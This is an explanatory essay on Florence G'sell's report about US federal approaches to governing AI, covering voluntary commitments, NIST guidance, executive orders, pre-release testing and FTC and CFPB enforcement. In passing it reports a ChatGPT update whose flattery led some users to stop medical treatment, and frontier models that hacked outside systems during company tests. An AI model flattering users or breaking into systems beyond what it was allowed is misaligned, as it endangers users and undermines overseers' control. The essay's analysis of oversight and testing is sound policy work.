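# Florence G'sell on United States federal and state approaches to regulating AI

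## How does Florence G'sell classify ways of governing AI?

Florence G'sell is a French professor of private law who studies how governments regulate digital technology. She is on leave from her chair at the University of Lorraine and is a visiting professor at Stanford University, where she leads the Program on Governance of Emerging Technologies. From 2019 to 2025 she held the Digital Governance and Sovereignty Chair at Sciences Po in Paris, according to her staff biography, Stanford Tech Impact and Policy Center's *Florence G'sell*. She started out in tort law (the law of compensation for harm) and comparative law, according to an earlier biography, Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Florence G'sell*.

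G'sell (2024), a July 2024 draft titled *Regulating under Uncertainty*, surveys how governments and companies were dealing with generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, code and other content. Its stated aim was to gather every option then "on the table" so that policymakers could learn from each other. Stanford later published a revised second edition, updated to September 2024. The web page for that edition, Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Regulating Under Uncertainty* (2024), repeats the draft's main claims almost word for word. G'sell is the only named author, but she had a team, in which Chris Suhler and Ashok Ayyar, with help from Nikta Shahbaz, researched US federal strategy and federal and state rules. The project grew out of a student policy course in spring 2023.

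### Statutes, orders, guidance and compute

A statute is a law that Congress passes for the whole country or a state legislature passes for its own state. It can impose duties on private companies, and courts can enforce them. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. It can direct agencies to use powers they already have, but it can't give them new ones, and the next president can revoke it. In January 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, President Biden's order on AI.

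Agencies issue both rules and guidance. Where Congress has given an agency the power to make rules, those rules bind companies much as a statute does. Guidance is advice, and a company that ignores it breaks no law. The White House's 2026 request that Congress override at least some state AI laws also has no legal force by itself. Morgan Lewis' *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center* (2026), a law firm's analysis, points out that those laws stay in force unless Congress acts.

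Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common rule of thumb for language models is 6 × parameters × tokens, where parameters are the adjustable values inside the model and tokens are the word fragments in its training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Legislators like this figure because developers can estimate it before training starts and it roughly tracks capability. But Winter and Bullock (2026) warn in *Radical Optionality* that a threshold fixed in a statute goes out of date as developers get more capability out of less compute. They would rather let an agency define which models the law covers, since an agency can revise a definition faster than a legislature can amend a law.

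### The dilemma

G'sell's first chapter opens with a dilemma that she thinks every new technology creates for legislators and AI makes worse. Acting aggressively against every hypothetical risk may stifle the technology, but holding back may mean missing the chance to steer it away from foreseeable harms. Legislators must also choose while most of the expertise is in private companies. She cites Stanford's AI Index, which counted 51 notable machine-learning models from industry in 2023 and 15 from academia.

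A government that wants to know whether it is acting too early or too late has to ask the companies it would be regulating, which have a stake in the answer.

### Three options

The lightest of G'sell's options is self-regulation, in which companies set and follow their own rules, with no binding public law behind them. One of her examples is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023 to share safety research and nonbinding best practices. She sees several advantages in this approach. The people writing the rules know the technology best and can change the rules as quickly as the models change. The industry pays for enforcement instead of taxpayers. If a government later decides to legislate, it can build on standards that experts have already worked out.

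Her doubts are mostly about incentives. AI companies are competing for market share, which tempts them to put performance ahead of safety, and the rules they write for themselves may favor their own interests. She also warns of rent-seeking, which means capturing wealth without creating any. (An industry standard that incumbents meet easily and newcomers can't afford would be an example.) Outsiders have trouble checking any of this because the big developers have become more secretive. She attributes some of that secrecy to genuine safety concerns and some to fear of competitors and lawsuits.

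In co-regulation, public authorities and companies draw up or apply standards together. A law might require companies to join an industry body, or a public authority might make the industry's own rules mandatory by approving them. One of G'sell's examples is the 2016 code on illegal hate speech that the European Commission agreed with Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube. Outside organizations regularly monitor how the companies apply it. Co-regulation can combine the industry's technical knowledge with regulators' concern for the public, but it risks regulatory capture, in which the industry uses its greater knowledge to bend the standards toward its own interests. G'sell adds that most such schemes still don't produce truly binding rules or a way to make sure companies follow them.

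The line between self-regulation and co-regulation is not always clear. G'sell classifies the promises that AI companies made to the White House in 2023 as self-regulation because they are non-binding. But she classifies the guidance of NIST, a US standards agency with no power to regulate, as co-regulation, although it is also non-binding. The two cases differ in how far officials took part in the drafting. A reader who takes "co-regulation" to mean enforceable duties will overestimate how much of it the United States had.

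Then there is ordinary government regulation, a binding law with someone to enforce it. G'sell thinks it is far more effective at preventing harm than self-regulation. It applies to every company, and an agency can compel developers to hand over information they would rather keep. Her list of objections is long all the same:

- Legislators often lack the expertise, and if they borrow it from industry, capture comes back in through the drafting.
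- Badly aimed or overly strict rules can suppress innovation, and heavy compliance costs favor the large companies that can afford them.
- The law may soon be obsolete. The EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, dates from 2016, and G'sell finds it a poor fit for generative AI.
- Enforcement needs technical experts as well, and they are scarce and expensive.

G'sell said again at a Stanford panel in October 2024 that rules are often outdated by the time they are final, according to The Stanford Daily's *Leaders in policy and tech call for balanced AI regulation* (2024).

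A government that chooses to legislate must also decide whether to regulate the technology or its uses. Regulating uses requires officials to anticipate what people will do with a model. G'sell doubts that they can when one model serves thousands of purposes, so she considers rules on the technology itself "particularly important."

### Where the United States, the EU and China fall

G'sell places governments on a continuum from a laissez-faire model, which "mostly characterizes" the United States, to command-and-control, which China uses. China requires providers to register tools that can influence public opinion, verify users' identities and train models to avoid prohibited content. The EU is in between. Its AI Act is binding, but companies and outside experts help write the codes that put parts of it into practice.

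Her concluding chapter classifies countries less neatly, and probably more accurately. She says that countries often mix the three options, and that the United Kingdom is the clearest case of laissez-faire. She writes that the United States favored self-regulation "until recently," and that federal agencies then took on a growing role.

The meaning of her phrase for the American approach, "encouraged self-regulation," shifts in a similar way. In chapter 1 of the draft, it describes the 2023 commitments, which companies made at the White House's request. *New Report Unpacks Governance Strategies and Risk Analysis for Generative AI*, a Stanford Cyber Policy Center news article about the published report, uses it for the whole US model, which it sets alongside China's and the EU's. The draft's last chapter also uses the phrase in this wider sense when it contrasts the United States with China.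 The narrow sense is more useful, because the wider one also covers state statutes and existing federal law, which are binding.

### Acting without complete information

G'sell's report is mostly descriptive, but she takes some positions. In both the draft and on the page for the revised edition, she writes that governments "cannot wait until they have perfect and complete information," because by then it may be too late to avoid "existential or unacceptable risks." She also argues that self-regulation needs at least an independent authority to inspect companies and confirm that they meet the standards they have adopted. Without one, she argues, companies can claim to be responsible while doing little more than improving their image. Watchdog groups help, but their efforts "may be insufficient," according to the published report as quoted in Krishnamurthy's *Governments must act on AI risks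 despite uncertainty, warns report*.

Meeting this minimum would rule out pure self-regulation, because an inspector needs a right of entry and a company that grants it voluntarily can withdraw it. G'sell herself lists monitoring by an independent body among the benefits of co-regulation. In a later interview with the French think tank Renaissance Numérique, *Regulating AI in a fragmented world* (2026), she goes further and calls for independent audits before a model reaches the market. She gives the example of a ChatGPT update that flattered users so much that it encouraged some to stop medical treatment. However, Neel Guha and colleagues, whom she cites in the draft, examined disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing, and concluded that each has its own problems in matching the rule to the harm.

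Howell (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, starts from the same uncertainty as G'sell but disagrees with her that governments shouldn't wait. Bronwyn Howell, a senior fellow at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, separates risk from uncertainty. To manage a risk, a regulator must be able to say what the harm is and how likely it is. Howell argues that nobody can do either with generative AI, because both the system and the society using it are unpredictable. She concludes that rules made in advance can't prevent the harms that matter here, and that some harm is inevitable while people learn. She prefers rules for specific uses, plus ways to remedy harm afterwards. HealthExec's *4 points crucial to the nimble regulation of GenAI* quotes a proposal from the same report for an insurance fund, possibly international, to compensate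 victims.

A follow-up article, AEI's *Regulating Complex and Uncertain AI Technologies* (2025), uses Britain's Locomotives Act of 1865 as a cautionary tale. The act required a person with a red flag to walk at least sixty yards ahead of every self-powered vehicle. According to the article, the rule did more harm than slowing vehicles down, because people learned to treat the machines as slow and failed to get out of the way after Parliament repealed the rule in 1896.

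This is a good argument against laws that list dangers in advance, and G'sell partly concedes it when she worries about law becoming obsolete. It is much weaker against her independent authority, because inspectors can look for problems that nobody predicted. Howell too sees some benefit in letting third parties evaluate models. Many of the harms on G'sell's list were also foreseeable by 2024, including voice-cloning scams and sexual images of children. And compensation works only for losses that somebody can pay for afterwards, so it can't address the existential risks that G'sell gives as a reason not to wait.

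Insurance also has a practical problem. G'sell now sees liability and insurance as the most likely route to governing AI in the United States, because she thinks an insurer could refuse to cover a model until an independent auditor has tested it. So far, insurers have mostly been refusing without making coverage conditional on an audit. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a report that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies.

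Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, propose a middle course between regulating now and waiting, which they call "radical optionality." Governments would avoid heavy regulation in the short term but spend heavily on the ability to regulate well later. They would first require developers to report to the government and publish their safety policies, then add independent audits. They would also protect whistleblowers and pay technical staff more. Bullock (2026) notes that the UK's AI Security Institute gets ten times the funding of its US counterpart. Winter and Bullock's main assumptions are that AI may within ten years change society as much as the industrial revolution did, and that building competent institutions takes years.

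This supports G'sell on timing. If agencies need years to hire people and learn to handle sensitive information, a government that waits for clear evidence will be unprepared when that evidence arrives. Winter and Bullock give the example of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. They say a developer who released a similarly capable model to the public without warning would probably have broken no law. But G'sell thinks binding rules on the technology itself are already important, while Winter and Bullock would mostly hold them back until the need is clear.

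Their plan could fail when it is needed, because even a fully staffed, well-informed agency could lack the legal power to act unless Congress had granted it in advance. They admit that people may not agree on when AI has become dangerous enough to regulate, and by their count Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023.

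## What did the Biden administration obtain from AI companies without a new law?

Congress passed no comprehensive AI law under President Biden, so his administration relied on persuasion, technical guidance and powers it already had under older laws. It began with persuasion in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which had no legal force. The Blueprint had five principles. AI systems should be safe and effective, they shouldn't discriminate, and they should respect people's privacy. People should know when a system affects them and why, and they should be able to opt out and reach a human. G'sell thinks the Blueprint was really meant for companies, which the administration hoped to nudge toward self-regulation, although the text addresses the reader as "you,"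 as if it were for consumers.

### The eight promises

In 2023 the White House asked for something more specific. Every company that signed its voluntary commitments accepted the same eight promises:

1. Have staff and outsiders attack models to find dangerous behavior, which is called red-teaming.
2. Share information about risks, and about attempts to get around safeguards, with other companies and governments.
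3. Protect unreleased model weights from theft, including theft by insiders. (Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model.)
4. Reward outsiders who find and report vulnerabilities.
5. Help users recognize AI-generated content, for example with watermarks.
6. Publish what models can and can't do, and which uses are appropriate.
7. Prioritize research on risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.
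8. Develop AI that helps with society's greatest challenges.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the voluntary commitments in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

The promises covered only future models. The July text applied to models more powerful than the best then available, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, while the September text applied to any model more powerful than the signatory's own best. Under the July wording, a company behind the frontier could release a series of improved models without the promises applying, as long as none was more powerful than the best models of mid-2023.

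G'sell reports that commentators praised the commitments but called them vague and unambitious, because the leading companies were already doing much of what they promised. Her worry about competition applies here too. Still, she thinks the promises "still have some teeth," because journalists and civil society groups watch the companies and embarrass those that break their word. The promises might also help set the standard of care in lawsuits, which is the level of caution a court expects from a reasonable company. If a company promised outside testing and then skipped it, someone harmed by its model could cite the promise as evidence of carelessness.

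### How the companies scored

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored all 16 companies on the eight commitments, using only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each quoted from the original text. Two of the researchers separately scored each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6 percent, and the whole team settled the rest.

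The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83.3 percent, followed by Anthropic (80.0), Google (76.7) and Microsoft (73.3). Apple came last with 13.3 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety association, took the top six places and averaged 74.4 percent, against 40.7 percent for the other companies. The July 2023 signatories scored 69.0 percent, against 44.6 percent for the September group.

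Scores varied even more between promises. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which also helps market them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government. The average score for rewarding outsiders who find bugs was 34.4 percent, and eight companies scored zero. Content labeling had the highest average, 92.2 percent, but many companies earned those points because they had no audio or image models. The eight companies that had such models averaged 83.9 percent.

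Companies scored lowest on weight security. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17 percent in their abstract and 22.9 percent in their results. The lower figure must be correct, because by their own account eleven companies scored zero and none of the other five met all three indicators, so the average can't exceed about 21 percent.

A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence that a company had kept its promise. The company may still have kept it, and apart from promise six, the companies never agreed to publish such evidence. Secrecy about weight security may even be sensible, since a detailed description of the defenses could help a thief. Some promises also didn't fit some signatories well. For example, a company that mostly uses other developers' models has few weights of its own to protect.

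The results still count against G'sell's first reason for optimism. Journalists and watchdogs can hold companies only to promises they can check, and the White House set up no way to monitor these. Wang and colleagues describe an earlier attempt by *MIT Technology Review*, which asked the seven original signatories what they had done and had to rely on brief answers from six of them. The scoring also supports the complaint that the commitments were vague. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organizations, even though end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The commitments didn't define "protecting children," so the researchers gave credit for any constructive step.

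G'sell's point about the standard of care is harder to test this way. Vague wording probably weakens it, because a court would first have to decide what the company had promised. The scores also don't measure how much the commitments changed what companies did. The companies that scored highest may already have been doing these things, as the critics suspected in 2023. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be precise, fit each company's role and require public reports on what the company did differently.

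### NIST's guidance

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It is voluntary and applies to any organization that builds or uses AI. It has four functions:

- **Govern:** decide who is responsible for AI risks and under what policies.
- **Map:** work out where a system will operate, whom it affects and what could go wrong.
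- **Measure:** test and track the risks.
- **Manage:** decide which risks to deal with first, and act on them.

A hospital that buys a diagnostic chatbot, for example, might put a named official in charge (govern), list the ways a wrong answer could hurt a patient (map), test the chatbot on past cases (measure), and restrict it to uses where it did well (manage). An accompanying playbook suggests specific actions for each of these four functions.

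This first version was not designed for generative AI, so Biden's October 2023 executive order required NIST to add a profile for it. NIST published a draft in April 2024, with input from a working group of more than 2,500 members. The profile sorts the risks that generative AI creates or worsens into 12 groups, including help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, leaks of personal data, and "confabulation," NIST's word for confident falsehoods. It recommends actions for each group under the four functions.

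G'sell considers this guidance "impactful by any measure." She notes that Microsoft, IBM and Anthropic had worked the framework into their practices, and that many companies commented on NIST's drafts. As a precedent, she cites NIST's earlier Cybersecurity Framework, which much of the private sector adopted although no law required it. She believes the AI framework also influenced Meta, Amazon and Google DeepMind, although they had not openly adopted it.

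G'sell's evidence shows that companies knew the framework and cited it, but not that they built safer systems because of it. In its description of Claude 3, which she cites, Anthropic says only that its approach to release draws on NIST's guidance. She also mentions a bipartisan proposal in Congress to make the framework binding, but the press release she cites describes a bill for federal agencies and their vendors. That bill would still have put pressure on AI companies, because the government is a large customer.

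### Executive Order 14110

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. It gave more than 50 federal bodies about 150 tasks, mostly writing reports, plans or guidance. For instance, the Department of Homeland Security had to assess how AI could help someone make weapons of mass destruction, and the Commerce Department had to study ways to label synthetic content. The White House later ordered agencies to appoint chief AI officers and to test and monitor any AI they used that could affect people's safety or rights. Biden said the order was no substitute for legislation. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, classifies the order as applying mainly to the government.

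A few provisions did bind companies. They relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 Korean War law that gives the president broad authority over domestic industry for national security. Biden used it to require two groups to report to the Commerce Department.

The first was developers of "dual-use foundation models," meaning broadly capable models that could seriously threaten national security, the economy or public health. Until Commerce set its own criteria, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the training data was mainly biological sequences. These developers had to report:

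- training that was under way or planned, and how they protected it from attack
- who owned and held the model weights, and how they secured them
- the results of red-team tests, and what they had done to make the model safer

The second group was owners of large computing clusters, who had to report each cluster's location and computing power. The threshold for a cluster was a capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second.

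G'sell's draft mistakenly gives the 10²⁶ threshold for models in operations "per second" as well. The order set that threshold as the total number of operations used in training, however long training took, and only the cluster threshold was a speed. A cluster running at its threshold speed would take a million seconds, about eleven and a half days, to perform 10²⁶ operations. The model threshold was ten times the AI Act's 10²⁵ and slightly above outside estimates for GPT-4, and was aimed at the next generation of models.

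The order also told Commerce to propose rules requiring cloud companies to verify foreign customers' identities and report any who trained large models that could be useful for cyberattacks. Commerce proposed the rules in January 2024 but had not finalized them when G'sell finished her draft.

Supporters liked that Biden's executive order avoided licensing and was friendly to openness, but Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani found a "glaring absence" of transparency requirements for model development. Other critics thought the order didn't take the dangers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, seriously enough. It mainly directed the Commerce Department to consult the public and write a report on them. G'sell replies that such criticism holds the president to "an exacting standard" because executive orders are limited by nature.

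That is a fair answer to anyone who expected Biden to create a licensing system by executive order, but it is less convincing on transparency. Biden's order required developers to give safety information only to the government, not to the public. Whether the Defense Production Act could have supported a duty to publish is a separate legal question.

The critics' views are also close to G'sell's own conclusions. On the page for her revised edition, G'sell calls transparency "critical" because nobody knows what generative AI's effects will be, and she wants both developers and outside parties to test models rigorously before deployment. The order met only part of that, since developers had to report the results of their red-team tests, but one that had tested very little would have had few results to report. The voluntary commitments included outside testing, but nobody could enforce them.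 Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that their red-teaming covered every risk area named in the commitments.

G'sell is more cautious about open models. She thinks they could keep AI from ending up in the hands of a few companies, as search engines and social media did. But bad actors can retrain them for their own purposes, and once a developer has released the weights, neither the developer nor a government can do much to stop them. If she is right, any useful check has to happen before release. The order's reporting duties could have given officials early warning of a large open model, but they gave nobody the power to stop or delay its release.

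### What survived the revocation

G'sell warned in her draft that the next president could rescind the order "entirely and start from scratch." President Trump revoked it in January 2025, about a year after most of its first deadlines. The binding reporting duties depended on the order and ended with it, but Wang and colleagues point out that nobody undid the voluntary commitments.

NIST released its framework nine months before the order, and the framework didn't depend on it. The agency also kept evaluating AI. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, describes a NIST program that grades models in selected areas using data unavailable elsewhere.

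The Biden administration set up the AI Safety Institute within NIST, starting with a consortium of more than 200 members. The institute's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were among the most substantial things the administration obtained, because they let government staff test the companies' models directly. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It now appears to be called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), since Trump has ordered agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence."

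The center still does some work with industry. In October 2026 the data company Scale AI released a test of models' chemistry risks, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). But ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) describes a "tiny" division that has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). In this state, the center is a poor basis for the outside testing G'sell wants, because nobody outside government can check findings it doesn't publish.

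### Federal testing policy in late 2026

Trump addressed frontier models again in June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The National Security Agency leads a classified process for measuring how good models are at cyber operations, and its director decides which of them count as "covered frontier models." Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order states that it doesn't authorize mandatory licensing.

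An earlier draft had proposed 90 days, according to PPC Land (2026). Trump canceled a signing event in May because he disliked the text, and Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying he didn't want to get in the way of the American lead over China.

Trump's new order only partly revives the safety review he had abolished, though PPC Land presents it as a revival. The new order is optional and deals with cyber capabilities, while Biden's required reports and covered any red-team result, whatever the danger. Trump's order goes further in one way, because officials can examine the model itself before release instead of reading the developer's account of it. It also replaces a compute threshold, which can go out of date, with a measurement of what the model can do.

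Outsiders can't see the rules. The White House finalized the voluntary framework in August but had not released it by September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. The framework was still secret in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called it a de facto licensing system and noted that outsiders could not tell which models it covered. Since the order rules out a license, that label fits only if developers feel unable to refuse.

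In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody independent can catch its errors. Liu proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the NSA's assessments. These centers already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for money. Their checks would come close to the outside testing that G'sell recommends, although the results might have to stay classified.

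The White House has also returned to seeking voluntary commitments. On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord with Trump. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as formalized self-regulation. It is also a clear case of what G'sell calls encouraged self-regulation. All of the signatories except xAI had also made the 2023 commitments. Microsoft and Amazon made those commitments but did not sign the 2026 accord.

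Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explains that under the accord, companies should have internal controls on frontier models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee all of this. The controls should also keep models from hacking into outside systems, which had happened during tests at several of these companies. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties.

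It now has dates, which makes it more specific than the 2023 commitments in at least that respect. The companies agreed at a December 3 meeting to form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies aim to have their board committees review compliance by the same date.

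The accord still falls short of the pre-release audits that G'sell now wants. Its auditors will check whether a company's controls work and report to the company's board, but the company can release a model without waiting for their findings.

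## How far could existing law and agencies reach AI companies?

Existing law has always applied to AI companies. A developer that copies books, or a lender whose software discriminates, can break a statute that doesn't mention AI. Federal agencies can enforce many such statutes without new legislation from Congress. G'sell's draft covers this older law at length, starting with the rules courts apply in private lawsuits.

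### Copyright, liability and privacy

Copyright takes up the most room. In the year and a half before G'sell finished her draft, authors, artists and media companies filed more than a dozen lawsuits over AI. They claimed that developers had trained models on their work without permission. The developers' main defense is fair use, an exception that allows copying without a license in some circumstances. Judges weigh four factors:

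- the purpose of the copying, including whether it is commercial
- the nature of the original work
- how much of the work the defendant copied
- the effect on the market for the original

Developers can cite a 2015 appeals court decision that let Google scan entire books for its search tool. The judges considered the tool highly "transformative," meaning it put the books to a new use, and Google limited how much text a user could see. Plaintiffs can cite the Supreme Court's 2023 decision against the Andy Warhol Foundation, which gave more weight to whether a copy serves the same commercial purpose as the original. No federal court had issued a final ruling on AI training when G'sell wrote. She thought it unwise to predict the result, since it could differ with each tool and each plaintiff.

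Liability for what a chatbot writes was just as unsettled. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from liability for content that others provide. G'sell thinks it is unlikely to protect AI output in general, and least likely to protect an invented accusation, because no third party wrote it. But a person defamed by a chatbot must still prove that the company was at fault, for example through negligence. That is difficult for any single output, but easier if someone had already warned the company. Damages are also hard to prove if only one user saw the false claim. Product liability law might reach more kinds of harm, such as bad medical advice, but no US court had yet decided that an AI model was a product, and free-speech protections might limit such claims.

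Privacy law has a large gap because Congress has passed no general privacy statute. Nearly a third of the states had one by early 2024, but these laws generally exempt information that is already lawfully public, so they do little to restrict developers who collect training data from the open web. They often let people correct or delete their data, but G'sell notes that nobody knows whether those rights extend to what a model has inferred about a person.

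In all three areas, somebody usually has to sue before a company learns what the law requires, but an agency can start an investigation without waiting for a lawsuit.

### The FTC and the deletion of models

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces competition law and protects consumers. Section 5 of the FTC Act, a statute more than a century old, lets the agency act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers that they can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

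In July 2023 the FTC began investigating whether OpenAI had engaged in unfair or deceptive practices involving data, security or risks of harm to consumers, including harm to their reputations. Such investigations are normally confidential, but the press obtained the FTC's formal demand for information. G'sell sees the investigation more as fact-finding than as the pursuit of an obvious violation. She connects it to then-FTC chair Lina Khan's wish to study a technology while it was still new. The FTC can compel a company to answer, unlike the journalists who checked on the 2023 promises.

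The FTC can also order a company to give up what it gained by breaking the law, a remedy called disgorgement. In algorithmic disgorgement, the FTC orders a company that trained a model on improperly obtained data to delete both the data and the model, because deleting the data alone doesn't remove what the model learned from it. G'sell counts five such orders by mid-2024, beginning with Cambridge Analytica in 2019.

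The most recent of the five, in December 2023, was against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. The company used facial recognition in its stores to pick out customers it thought likely to shoplift or cause other trouble. The system produced thousands of false matches. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid had used the technology without reasonable safeguards. The settlement required Rite Aid to destroy the model and banned it from using AI facial recognition.

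The Rite Aid case fits the test for unfairness well, because being mistaken for a thief is a real injury and a shopper can do little to avoid a camera's error. The deletion order fits the usual definition of algorithmic disgorgement less well, since the FTC objected mainly to how Rite Aid used the system rather than how it got the data. The FTC was evidently willing to order deletion for careless use too.

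G'sell calls model deletion a potent deterrent. It would be a far heavier penalty for a company like OpenAI than for Rite Aid, which could keep selling medicine without its model. The severity of the penalty should make developers more careful, but it would probably also make commissioners more reluctant to order deletion, especially if many other businesses had built products on the model.

### Credit decisions that nobody can explain

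The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) enforces federal law on consumer finance. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses someone credit must give specific reasons. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB said that this duty still applies when the lender's algorithm is too complex for anyone to identify the reasons, and that a lender can't defend itself by saying it doesn't understand its own methods.

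The duty is quite demanding. If the age of an applicant's car was a main reason for a refusal, the lender has to say so, even if the applicant can't see why it matters. Telling applicants only that they failed to reach the qualifying score isn't enough. Some lenders use separate software to explain a model's decisions afterwards, but these explanations are approximations, and the lender must be able to confirm that they are accurate. That may be impossible with the most opaque models.

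In a second circular on the subject, the CFPB (2023) said that lenders using AI could not rely on the checklist of reasons in the agency's sample forms if those reasons did not match the actual reasons for their decisions.

G'sell argues that a company that can't explain its model can't comply with a duty to explain, however many engineers and lawyers it hires. She thinks large enough penalties may lead companies to keep such models out of sensitive decisions until they understand them better. A legislature could therefore use what looks like a harmless disclosure rule to restrict opaque models without having to define or ban them.

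The argument is plausible, but it rests on incentives, and G'sell gives no example of a lender that dropped a model because of the rule. The rule also requires a lender only to name the factors that counted against an applicant, not to explain how or why they did. A lender can therefore use a model that nobody fully understands, as long as it can reliably identify the main factors behind each refusal. This duty covers only credit. Colorado's privacy rules come closest to extending it, since they require companies to explain in plain language the logic of automated profiling in areas such as housing, jobs and insurance. G'sell doubts that a company using generative AI to screen résumés could easily give such an explanation.

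### Employment and medical devices

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces laws against job discrimination, issued guidance in 2022 and 2023 on how disability law and the Civil Rights Act apply to hiring software. In April 2023 it joined the FTC, the CFPB and the Justice Department in promising to use their existing powers against biased AI.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can act earlier, because it authorizes medical devices before companies sell them. By May 2024, it had authorized 882 devices that used AI or machine learning. It has issued draft guidance on devices whose models change as they learn from new data. G'sell thinks this experience could help anyone designing a licensing agency for AI in general, since approving a model once gives little assurance about it after it changes.

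### Why enforcement matters so much to G'sell

G'sell concludes that enforcement will be at least as important as legislation. She expects detailed rules to go out of date, so she wants agencies to keep explaining how existing rules apply to new situations. This requires AI experts, who are scarce and expensive.

Existing law has an advantage over the White House's voluntary commitments because companies can't opt out of it. It was also ready to use in 2023, and it may work better than a new AI statute for harms that an agency already understands, such as a false accusation of theft or an unexplained refusal of credit.

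Existing law does much less about the dangers G'sell cites as reasons not to wait. Apart from the FDA's power over medical devices, the powers she describes mostly apply after a product is in use. None lets an agency test a general-purpose model for dangerous abilities before its release. The Supreme Court also narrowed agencies' room to make rules in 2024, when it decided in *Loper Bright* that judges should no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute.

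Enforcement also depends on who runs the agencies. Biden's executive order could only encourage independent agencies to use their powers, and a new president can appoint leaders who are unwilling to use them. Under such leaders, an agency can stop enforcing a statute that is still in force.

### The Rytr reversal

Rytr sells an AI writing assistant. In September 2024 the FTC took action against it and four other companies in a sweep called Operation AI Comply, according to Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr*. The FTC alleged that subscribers could use the tool to produce fake customer reviews, and that some had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews. Rytr settled and accepted a ban on offering any AI service for writing reviews.

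In his July 2025 AI Action Plan, President Trump told the FTC to review all its final orders and seek to change any that "unduly burden AI innovation." On December 22, 2025, the FTC set the Rytr order aside. This was its first action under the plan, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*.

The commissioners gave a legal reason as well as a political one. In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, they write that a supplier is responsible for a customer's deception when it provides the deceptive material itself, sells something inherently deceptive, or knows or has reason to know that the customer will break the law. They found that the 2024 complaint showed none of these. They also found that it failed the test for unfairness because it gave no adequate grounds to think that consumers had been or would be hurt. They quote Andrew Ferguson, now the chairman,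 who had argued that the complaint's theory would also condemn makers of pencils and typewriters.

This is a serious argument, because the complaint never identified a fake review that anyone had published. But neither the complaint nor the statute had changed since the commission approved the order a year before the December 2025 reversal. The commissioners voting had changed. Ferguson had dissented in 2024, and by the reversal he was one of two members, both Republicans, on a commission with five seats, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025). Rytr settled in 2024 and consented to the reversal, so no judge has ruled on either view.

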